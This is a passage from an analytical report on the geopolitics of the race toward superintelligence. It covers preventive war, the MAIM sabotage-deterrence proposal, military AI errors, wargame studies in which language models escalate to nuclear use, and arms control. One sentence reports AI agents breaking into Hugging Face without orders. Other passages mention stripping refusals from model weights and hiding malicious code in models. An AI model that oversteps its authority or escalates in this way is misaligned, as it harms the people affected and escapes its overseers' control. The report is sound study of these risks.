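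A war over Taiwan would be dangerous whatever started it. Fearon lists Taiwan with Berlin, Cuba and Kashmir as places nuclear powers may care about enough to risk escalation. A blockade meant only to deny chips to American companies could draw China and the United States into the kind of war that makes preventive attacks a bad choice in the worked example.

### Would faster progress be safer?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks a faster race could make war less likely. In her volume with colleagues, which also contains Fearon's chapter on nuclear weapons, she argues that the danger is greatest before AGI, when states know that something important is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty contributed to repeated crises. A faster race would shorten the period of uncertainty,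 leaving less time for such crises.

Kreps also expects AGI to help governments understand each other. It could estimate how sanctions would affect an economy, how a blockade would affect domestic politics, or how likely a clash between allies was to spread. She proposes that governments and companies build their own simulations, rather than rely on one global system, but test them with shared methods so that rivals at least start from similar forecasts.

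She wants the race to be open as well as fast. Her argument assumes that governments and leading companies can see test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress, though not every technical detail. Hardware audits, records of computing power and electricity use patterns could provide some of this information. She acknowledges that a state might gain by hiding its work while others were open, and that an AI could mislead governments that trusted it too much.

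Her argument applies best to wars that start from misunderstanding, and much less to the commitment problem. In the worked example, both states know everything, including exactly how far power will shift, and they still fight. A state that clearly sees a rival's dominance approaching could be more frightened than one that only vaguely suspects it. A rapid shift in power is also one of the conditions that the RAND study associates with preventive attack. Slow progress gives the declining state a better chance in the second period, and in the example, raising that chance from 0.05 to 0.3 kept the peace.

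Speed could still help if the dangerous period were too short for any rival to prepare an attack. But few leaders could count on that, and a rival that had planned ahead might need only days. Haste would also reduce safety and increase secrecy, as racing usually does. Most of the benefit of Kreps's proposal seems to come from openness, and states could be more open without moving faster.

### Can the leader promise restraint?

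*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026) recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Patell and Guest examine how the leading country, which they assume to be the United States, could make its restraint believable. It would have to convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI made this easy. Patell and Guest call such a threat "trampling" and point out that restraint would serve American interests, since even a war that the United States won could be extremely damaging to it.

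The promise does not have to be completely convincing. Suppose that in the worked example's costly war, with a later chance of 0.05, being conquered counts as −1, whether it follows a lost war now or trampling later. Fighting now is then worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.3. If the chance of trampling is r, peace can be worth up to 1 − r, so the declining state attacks only if it thinks r is above 70%. A promise that lowers its estimate from 80% to 60% would prevent the war, even though the state would still think trampling more likely than not.

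A rival's estimate may start well below that. To expect to be trampled, the rival has to believe that AI can give a decisive advantage, that the United States will get it, and that the United States will use it to trample others. If the rival thinks each of these is 70% likely given the ones before, it puts the chance of being trampled at only about 34%. It might also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the promise would have to last only until then.

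Making the promise believable is still difficult. An aggressive government would gain even more than a restrained one by avoiding a preventive war, so it would copy any signal that merely cost money to send. A signal works better if the government loses money only when it breaks the promise. For example, the United States could place assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its word. But superintelligence could make the economy grow so much that any such penalty would look small. A trillion dollars is about 3% of annual American output today and would be about 0.3% if the economy grew tenfold.

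Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. There is also a type shift problem, because the people in charge may change, or power may change what they want. A Chinese leader who trusted one American president would have to consider the next one too.

The United States could instead try to make itself unable to use AI to violate other countries' sovereignty. Developers could write respect for that sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI should behave, and train their models to refuse to help with an attack. No one yet knows how to make such refusals reliable, and someone with a model's weights can often remove them for little money. A rival would also need to know that the United States had no secret model without the restriction, and that its restricted models would not help build one. Even a model that refused all military work could make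 scientific discoveries that people then turned into weapons.

Patell and Guest recommend combining several imperfect measures, including regular diplomacy that would show whether rivals found the measures convincing. They think restraint is most promising when rivals are unsure what American AI can do and what the United States wants. They expect these measures would not be enough if a rival were certain that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage and meant to use it.

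## Could the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

The threat of sabotage might restrain states even when promises do not. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War stand-off in which a superpower that launched a nuclear attack could expect the other to destroy it in return.

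### How the threat would work

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a superintelligence project threatens a rival government's survival whether or not the project keeps control of its AI. If it loses control, the AI may destroy the rival along with everyone else, and if it keeps control, its owner can dictate terms. The rival therefore has a reason to stop the project without waiting to find out which will happen.

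The activity they most want to deter is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large population of AIs does AI research without human researchers. This could start an intelligence explosion. A state that saw a rival preparing one could respond at five levels:

1. Spying on the developer's staff, messages and buildings
2. Covert sabotage, such as quietly spoiling a training run
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants
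4. Physical strikes on the same sites
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI

Each step gives the target a chance to back down before the next. Hendrycks and colleagues think states would probably not need physical strikes.

A country could try to protect its data centres from sabotage by burying them. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as normal construction, so a site that takes two years above ground might take six to ten. The project could cost several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage the site before it opened. Hendrycks and colleagues would prefer states to agree not to bury their data centres. They cite as a precedent the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which kept the United States and the Soviet Union vulnerable to each other.

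Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to explain the five levels to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a war. They want data centres to be built far from cities. Inspections would help states tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs chatbots, and AI inspectors might one day check a site's code and report only whether the site was following the rules. They see the stand-off, which they don't expect to last for decades, as a way to gain time for something more stable.

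### A forecast and a proposal

MAIM is both a forecast and a proposal. Hendrycks and colleagues write that it already describes the position of the AI superpowers, because sabotage is fairly easy and no great power would accept a rival's monopoly. They say states should preserve this situation and make it safer.

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates how likely the forecast is to come true. He assumes that the United States leads and China is the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power. If so, he sees a 60% chance that China would attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months. If that happened, he sees a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance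 that all of them happen.

The same numbers imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. Sabotage therefore fails to restrain the United States in two cases for every three in which it succeeds, and some of those failures could end in a major war. The 25% chance of success also includes cases in which China has already attacked. These estimates are one researcher's judgement, and as Delaney notes, the steps affect each other. For example, China might never attack if it expected fierce retaliation, and the United States might never race if it expected to have to give in.

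Whether states should build on MAIM depends partly on values. Delaney points out that someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause might accept some strikes on data centres to get one, while someone more worried about nuclear war would not. People also disagree about how much worse a future dominated by the United States would be than one it shared with China.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

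| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What crosses the line | A nuclear attack | A project that could bring dominance or escape control |
| What the offender stands to lose | Its cities | Its AI project, at least for a while |
| What the other side can see | Missiles in flight | Large buildings, but not easily what the AI inside can do |
| How certain the damage is | Almost certain | Unknown |
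| What the response is for | To punish an attack | To prevent a capability |

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective. They think MAIM lacks four of them, including a clear line and a shared understanding of the rules, and they are unsure about the other three. Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, replied to this and other critiques in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025). They object that their critics are judging MAIM as a form of retaliation, and argue that a state that sabotages a project before it succeeds doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike.

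They are right about this, but it makes MAIM less like the arrangement that kept the Cold War from becoming a nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which they call pre-emption. Strictly speaking, it was prevention, since Iran was not about to launch a nuclear attack. The comparison also counts against the hope that the threat alone will be enough, because Iran continued to enrich uranium despite years of threats and sabotage, and Israel and the United States eventually bombed the country.

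Michael Mazarr of RAND goes further in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither superpower could gain by striking first, and each made both safer by hiding missiles in submarines. Under MAIM, a country that hid its data centres equally well would alarm its rival and might provoke an attack. The missile treaty is therefore only a partial precedent, because it left cities exposed but did nothing to expose the missiles meant for retaliation.

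### Where is the line?

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. The target must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the line it has been warned not to cross, and the threatening state must be able to monitor that line and explain it clearly. The threatening state must also have the ability and the will to carry out its threat. The threatened harm must exceed the gain from crossing the line, and the target must take both into account.

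Abecassis considers the line the biggest weakness. A government can "salami-slice", or advance in steps so small that none seems worth a war. This might happen without any plan to deceive. OpenAI estimates that the share of short research tasks its agents finish on their own doubled between March and October 2026. If that share keeps rising, no single month will stand out as the one in which people stopped being necessary. A foreign government has to judge this progress from a distance, when even developers often cannot predict what their next model will be able to do and can improve a model a good deal after its main training ends.

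Abecassis also finds the argument circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but without inspections, a state can't tell when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence often works without a precise red line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, but no rival has yet taken down the American power grid. Delaney, who accepts part of their reply, adds that Russia is more careful because it cannot be sure which flights into NATO airspace would be shot down.

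These examples help less than they seem to, because both governments would notice a nationwide blackout in the United States, even if they had disagreed beforehand about where the line was. An AI recursively improving itself inside a company's data centre might be hard to distinguish from ordinary heavy use.

A rival also needs time to act. Abecassis fears that a recursion could move too fast for a rival to identify it and react, while Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that it would take months to years to produce superintelligence. Months would be enough only if the rival noticed near the beginning. Spies might well notice, since Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most laboratories as remarkably lax, but MAIM then depends on security staying lax. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM may not want laboratories to reach the highest level of security, because a rival that can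 see into a project is less likely to bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. Security would therefore have to be strong enough to stop terrorists but weak enough for Chinese intelligence to get through, which is possible only because governments have better hackers.

MIRI instead proposes drawing the line much earlier, for instance at advanced chip factories or at how much compute a country gathers in one place. Inspectors can count chips far more easily than measure how independently an AI does research. But such a line would also stop useful projects, including many that Hendrycks and colleagues want to spare. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states might need earlier lines if a recursion proved too close to superintelligence, though they expect transparency to make those lines enforceable.

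### Would sabotage stop a project?

Abecassis doubts that sabotaging either the training or the equipment would do more than slow an AI project. Developers watch training runs closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In war games he has seen, the United States and China often sabotage each other's AI, and both carry on at a slower pace.

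Wildeford and Delaney add that a country could rebuild its data centres or spread training over many sites. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier AI currently needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to bury easily. They also think powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. This is a good answer for the near future, because if one or two sites do most of the training, an attacker needs to hit only a few targets rather than hundreds. It weakens if developers learn to train well across many smaller sites.

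In a close race, sabotage might also succeed just by delaying a rival. But if each side slows the other, as in the war games, the gap between them may not change. Delaney describes an easier method, in which China hides malicious code in an American model or merely claims to have done so. The Pentagon might then be afraid to let the model control weapons, even if it was the best in the world.

Keeping sabotage secret can make it a weaker deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without sabotage, so an attacker could hide behind what looks like a technical fault. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not require anyone to know who carried out an attack, and fear of further losses might make a developer cautious. But Hendrycks and Khoja also say that early attacks can warn a rival that it has crossed a line, and a developer who blames a software bug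 will miss the warning. An attack that the target can recognise is a clearer warning, but it also gives the target someone to retaliate against.

Wildeford and Delaney think fear of that retaliation could deter the saboteur. The first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide that living with American superintelligence was less dangerous than risking nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments understand the stakes, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also note that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already routinely spy on rivals and prepare attacks. This makes the lower levels of the ladder quite believable but adds little to the credibility of the upper ones.

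### Why a threatened state might race anyway

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, also objected that a state would lose about as much by giving up its project as it would to sabotage, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection in their reply.

Suppose a state values a successful project at 1 and no project at 0, and sabotage has a probability q of ending the project. Racing is then worth 1 − q on average and stopping is worth 0, so the state races even if sabotage has a 99% chance of succeeding.

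The threat can work if sabotage does extra damage, k, or if stopping brings a benefit, s. The benefit might be that the rival stops too and both keep their civilian AI. Racing is now worth (1 − q) − qk, and the state holds back when this is less than s, which means when

q > (1 − s)/(1 + k).

| Extra damage (k) | Benefit of stopping (s) | Sabotage deters if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|
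| 0 | 0 | Never |
| 0.5 | 0 | 67% |
| 0 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 47% |

Threatening extra damage could make deterrence work, but it is dangerous. Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which convinces a state that its plan will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which convinces it that it will suffer even if the plan succeeds. Abecassis thinks sabotage cannot deny a state superintelligence reliably enough, so MAIM would have to rely on punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which are much more likely to lead to war.

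Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and the threat of sabotage might steer it away from the riskiest methods. If it hardened its sites and refused to negotiate, its rivals would at least know what they were facing. They doubt that any state would keep racing in those conditions. Their best argument is that rivals would rather make a deal in which each can check the other than race all-out. In the example, a benefit of 0.3 has slightly less effect than extra damage of 0.5, and it requires no bombing. MAIM therefore looks more promising as support for an agreement than as a substitute for one.

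### Would the threat make war likelier?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's most serious objection is that MAIM could cause the war it is meant to prevent. They warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would search the other's AI programme for signs of danger, with poor information and no clear threshold, knowing that waiting too long might leave it helpless.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without orders from any government, which makes this worry more concrete. If they had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead, Beijing could easily have taken it for sabotage. Under MAIM, Chinese officials would already have had a list of responses.

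Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, not from MAIM. They argue that without MAIM, frightened governments would still attack, but with less warning and fewer rules. They also reject the charge that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive", since they see it as self-defence against a state seeking total power.

The disagreement depends on what governments would do if nobody had proposed MAIM. If they would attack anyway, it is better that they start with a cyberattack and explain themselves than start with missiles. But Burdette and Demelash consider a preventive war over AGI unlikely in absolute terms. If they are right, a doctrine under which states prepare such attacks could turn an unlikely danger into a constant one. The case for MAIM therefore depends on how likely governments are to attack without it, and Delaney's 25% estimate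 is weak support.

Another reason Mazarr thinks governments would not attack is that he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields. No country would then face a sudden choice between striking and submitting. He proposes almost the reverse of MAIM: the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI, and each would make its own AI industry harder to destroy. If progress turned out to be sudden, those promises would be as hard to trust as any other promise from a rising power.

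The threat is also less mutual than the name suggests. Russia has no frontier AI project to lose, so the United States could not restrain it by threatening sabotage. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because it cannot compete in any other way. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that such a country might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

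### Data centres under attack in 2026

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed close enough to a third in Bahrain to damage it, Fortune (2026) reported. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The United States and Israel also attacked data centres in Tehran linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to a Bloomberg report cited in UNN's *Data centers have become new strategic targets in the Middle East war*.

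The damage in the Emirates lasted. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that AWS warned within days that recovery would be slow. Six months later, the company said it could not restore data customers had stored only at two of the sites, according to Mint's *Decoded*. Most customers had resumed work in other regions using backups or copies.

In October, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. Mint reports that the sites housed three supercomputers with Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia will find hard to replace because of export restrictions. The attack put several modules out of operation at Yandex's 63-megawatt site in Kaluga, though Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* reports that nobody had confirmed the data centre was the intended target.

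These attacks show that drones can disable a large data centre. Damage to power or cooling can shut it down even if the servers still work. The attacks also support the critics who expect projects to recover, but a developer with a backed-up model would still need enough spare chips elsewhere to continue training, and few companies keep a second frontier-sized cluster idle.

The attacks are much weaker evidence about deterrence. All of them took place during existing wars, and none is known to have aimed at stopping a bid for superintelligence. The Revolutionary Guards said the Amazon sites were supporting enemy intelligence, according to The News International's *AI data centres become new frontline in modern warfare*. Ukraine hit data centres in nuclear-armed Russia without facing nuclear retaliation, but it had already been bombing refineries and airfields there for years. A Chinese strike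 on American soil in peacetime would be a far greater shock.

The attacks do weaken one of Wildeford and Delaney's arguments, that governments regard missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. Several governments evidently now consider them acceptable in wartime. Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute told The News International that he expects armies to target data centres frequently in future.

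After the March strikes, AWS urged customers to move critical work out of the region, as Fox Business' *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East* reported. This is a much smaller step than frontier developers burying their training sites or scattering them across a continent. Frelinger and Mueller call for a more resilient American AI industry, but that doesn't show that anyone has built one. If developers do start to spread out their sites, they may only want to protect their business from drones, but this would still weaken MAIM.

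## Could AI in weapons and command systems turn a crisis into a war?

A crisis could also become a war without superintelligence, if the ordinary AI that armed forces use to sort intelligence, choose targets and steer drones made mistakes. In January 2026 Hegseth announced a plan to give AI tools to the Pentagon's three million soldiers and civilians "at all classification levels", according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*. China wants similar tools. *China’s Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024 for work such as command, surveillance and targeting.

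Suppose an American destroyer and a Chinese frigate are facing each other in the South China Sea during a dispute over a reef. Dozens of drone boats and aircraft surround each ship, and neither government wants a fight. One night a Chinese drone boat develops a steering fault and heads straight for the destroyer. AI could make this incident worse by leaving less time to decide, raising a false alarm, making bad advice look reliable, or letting each side's machines react to the other's.

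### Less time to decide

If the boat is 6 kilometres away and moving at 40 knots (about 20 metres a second), the destroyer's captain has five minutes, enough time to radio the frigate and ask what is happening. A missile flying just below the speed of sound would cover 30 kilometres in about 100 seconds, and one flying at three times the speed of sound would take about 30 seconds.

Navies faced fast missiles long before AI, but the newer danger is that many drones could attack together, controlled by software that reacts faster than any crew. A captain who thinks an approaching boat may be the first of fifty could lose the ship while waiting for an answer on the radio, and so may let the ship's software open fire without further approval. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to push armed forces further toward this kind of automation.

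People also make serious mistakes under time pressure. In December 2024, during the American campaign against Yemen's Houthi rebels, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American fighter jets and shot one down. Several of the navy's accidents in that campaign depended on seconds of reaction time, according to The Independent's *Stress of Houthi combat was a key factor in series of costly Navy mishaps*. It is therefore fairer to compare AI with exhausted crews than with perfect ones.

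### False and manipulated warnings

Software on the destroyer now reports that the boat is attacking. Suppose the software is right 99% of the time, both for hostile boats and for harmless ones. If one in 10,000 approaches is a real attack, it will produce about 100 false alarms for every correct one, so an alarm has about a 1% chance of being true. If a crisis raises the share of real attacks to one in 100, that chance rises to 50%. A captain who remembers only that the software is 99% accurate would fire too readily in both cases.

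An enemy can also cause false alarms on purpose. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes how Chinese troops learn to change the way their vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed bad data to an opponent's AI. Such deception is ordinary in wartime, but in a crisis it could backfire, because the opponent might mistake the false data for an attack and strike back.

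Someone outside the dispute could do the same. In June 2021, false signals on a public ship-tracking system showed a British and a Dutch warship approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, although both were in port in Odesa. Nobody acted on the signals, but automated forces might have less time to check.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN on 18 September that a similar error had almost caused a confrontation that spring, during the war with Iran. The false report said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analysis summarised in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan wrongly dates the incident to 26 September, eight days after CNN published its story.

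An analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot secret intercepts and public information, including details from a ship's manifest. The chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and officers who received it treated it as normal intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Four sources told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely and found the mistake.

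This account rests entirely on unnamed sources. CNN could not establish what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. The Pentagon has not confirmed the account and told the Daily Beast that it does not comment on specific intelligence reports, according to *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*.

One source said the report "almost started a war", which may be an exaggeration. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and the US Navy shadowed it for weeks. Inspectors found no such chemicals on board. American intelligence had evidently made this kind of mistake without a chatbot, and the affair angered Beijing but did not lead to fighting.

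But the Yinhe dispute lasted long enough for diplomats to arrange an inspection. In 2026 the error seems to have been discovered only just before the boarding. Intelligence officials told CNN that the spread of AI is pressuring analysts to produce reports faster, and one source said AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster".

### Overconfidence from AI advice

Using AI a second time to write the report may have made the finding look more reliable without making it so. Suppose an officer thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and one good report raises the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. A second, independent report of the same quality would raise them to 81 to 1, or about 99%. If the second report is only a rewrite of the first, the odds stay at 9 to 1. An officer who mistakes it for independent evidence will think the chance of error is about 1% when it is 10%.

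The destroyer's captain could make this mistake. Suppose the ship's software puts the chance of an attack at 90%, and an AI summary from fleet headquarters supports that estimate. The captain takes the summary as confirmation, though it is based on the same radar data. After the CNN story, the Chinese AI analyst Tian Feng told Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that people should keep to the old practice of checking information against several sources. This works only if they can tell which sources are independent.

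Keeping a person in charge does not remove the problem. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and the soldiers trusted the classification.

### Automated forces that react to each other

The captain fires on the boat. Suppose both the Chinese and American drones have orders to fire 1.5 shots for every shot they receive. One shot then leads to 1.5, then 2.25, and about 58 by the tenth response. If each response takes ten seconds, the tenth comes in less than two minutes, when both captains may still be trying to find out who fired first.

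If the American drones instead fired only one shot for every two they received, each full round would multiply the shooting by 1.5 × 0.5, or 0.75, and the exchange would die out. One side's restraint can therefore stop the spiral, even if the other side's drones are aggressive. But navies keep such rules secret, so neither could predict how its drones would interact with the other's.

Something similar happened in financial markets on 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down by several per cent within minutes, before they recovered most of the loss. Stock exchanges can stop trading when prices fall too fast, but no shared authority could halt a battle between two rival navies. There is no publicly known case of two countries' automated weapons escalating a clash by themselves.

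After such a clash, the two governments would still have to decide whether to keep fighting, and the use of drones might make it easier to stop. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, Trump approved a retaliatory strike and then called it off, saying that it would have killed about 150 people, while the drone had carried nobody. He would have found it harder to call off the strike if Iran had killed an American crew. In the imagined incident, the governments could stop more easily if the drones hit only each other than if they also hit the frigate with its sailors on board.

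### Language models as national leaders

Several researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see whether they escalate. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had eight copies of the same model run eight countries for 14 simulated days. Each could choose from 27 actions, which ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, one neutral, one after an invasion and one after a cyberattack, and ran each combination ten times. In the neutral scenario, the average shares of violent actions were:

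| Model | Violent but non-nuclear | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.00% | 0.21% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 2.58% | 0.20% |
| GPT-4-Base | 5.65% | 7.08% |

Even a very low rate can be alarming when countries take hundreds of actions. GPT-3.5's 0.21% meant an average of 1.2 nuclear actions per simulation. GPT-4-Base was by far the most violent, but it had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. It once generated the justification "We have it! Let's use it" for a nuclear attack. All five models tended to build up their armed forces, even though they could have disarmed.

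These models are now very old. Rivera and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and acknowledge that different instructions could have made the models more or less aggressive. They also suggest the models may have escalated because they were trained on academic writing about war, which discusses how countries get into conflicts more than how they get out of them.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in a more demanding game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. They had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game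 replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the affected player knew it was an accident.

The models used nuclear weapons with little sign of the taboo that has restrained human leaders, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. Threats led opponents to escalate more often than to comply. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. Human leaders did both to end the Cuban missile crisis, when Khrushchev withdrew his missiles and Kennedy privately agreed to remove American ones from Turkey.

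Deadlines greatly changed the results. Against the other models, Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 went from winning none to winning 75%. One model that seemed passive in open-ended games was willing to launch strategic nuclear attacks when it would otherwise have lost at the deadline. An armed force that tested an AI adviser only in exercises without deadlines could therefore badly misjudge how the adviser would behave in a real crisis.

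The games are much weaker evidence about how governments would behave. Nothing real was at stake, there were only 21 games, and every game produced a winner, which a real nuclear war might not. People didn't play Payne's game for comparison, though he cites a 2024 experiment on a crisis between the United States and China in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts. No government is known to let a language model choose its actions in a nuclear crisis, and a president could reject a model's advice. But Rivera and colleagues worry that busy officials might come to follow an AI's advice with little thought, so that in practice the AI would be making the decisions.

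### AI in nuclear command

AI can affect a nuclear decision long before anyone gives an order to launch. It can interpret signals from warning satellites and radar, summarise intelligence about the enemy's intentions, or suggest targets. A president who insists on making the final decision may still depend on AI for most of what he knows about the attack.

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep people in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement is narrower because it does not mention the warnings and intelligence that inform the decision. The analysis that Al Bayan summarises proposes extending human control to early-warning systems and to cyber operations against critical infrastructure.

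These statements are political promises without inspections or penalties, and none of them covers Russia, India, Pakistan, North Korea or Israel. In February 2023 the United States included a similar nuclear promise in its declaration on military AI, then dropped it from the version that other countries endorsed that November.

The pledges also don't say how much time or independent information a person must have. *Governing Military AI Amid a Geopolitical Minefield* (Csernatoni, 2024) notes that the speed, complexity and opacity of automated weapons can make human control of them increasingly meaningless. An officer with four minutes to approve a recommendation that nobody can check might satisfy the wording of a pledge without having much control.

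Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would respect such a limit, and they point to the Soviet "dead hand" as a precedent. The Soviet Union built this system, called Perimeter, in the 1980s to retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. Commanders would switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command, a few officers in a protected bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. By most accounts, the Soviet leadership considered a fully automatic version and rejected it, so Perimeter is a precedent for automating most of the decision while leaving the last step to people.

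A dead hand, a system that retaliates automatically after a nuclear attack, could also calm a crisis, because leaders who are sure of retaliation have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind. Such a state might want a dead hand if it feared that AI could help a rival find its missiles. But a badly designed one could start a nuclear war if its sensors and communications failed at the same time.

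### How AI could calm a crisis

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Sunlight reflected off high clouds had triggered a false detection by one of its satellites. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. The incident is a good argument for keeping people involved, but also for better software, since software that could distinguish the reflections from launches would not have raised the alarm.

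In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Crew members believed the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's computers had recorded it climbing. An AI assistant that pointed out the contradiction might have prevented the attack. Rendall and colleagues accept that advanced AI could be less prone than people to the emotions and mental shortcuts that cause such mistakes. But they also cite Payne's argument that an AI built to expect purely rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

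Faster analysis could also give leaders more time. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and officers need 15 to assess the warning, a president has at most 15 minutes to decide. If AI cuts the assessment to five minutes, the president has up to 25. The extra time helps only if the government uses it to check the warning or contact its rival, rather than to attack sooner.

AI could also help governments monitor agreements by searching satellite photographs for new missile silos, or reassure them in a crisis by showing that a rival's ships were still in port. It would be much less useful for checking promises about automated weapons, because a photograph of a drone does not show when its software will open fire.

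In the imagined incident, a well-designed assistant might detect that the boat's path fits a steering fault and that the frigate is not preparing to attack. It could also warn the captain that headquarters is relying on the same radar data as the ship. But the navy would have to choose how readily the assistant reports an attack. Software that almost never misses an attack will usually raise more false alarms, and a navy that has just lost a ship to a missed attack may accept them.

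## Can the rivals agree to limit the competition?

A navy can program its own drones to hold fire, but it needs some agreement before it can count on its rival's drones to do the same. Though they were enemies, the United States and the Soviet Union signed several arms control agreements during the Cold War because each expected to be safer if both accepted limits.

For an agreement to limit the competition to succeed, both countries must prefer mutual restraint to a race, each must be able to detect the other's cheating in time to respond, and the cheater must not gain much in the meantime.

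### Two versions of the same choice

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the scores a supporter of racing might give each outcome. Each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Racing scores higher whatever the rival does, so both countries race and end up with 2 when they could have had 3.

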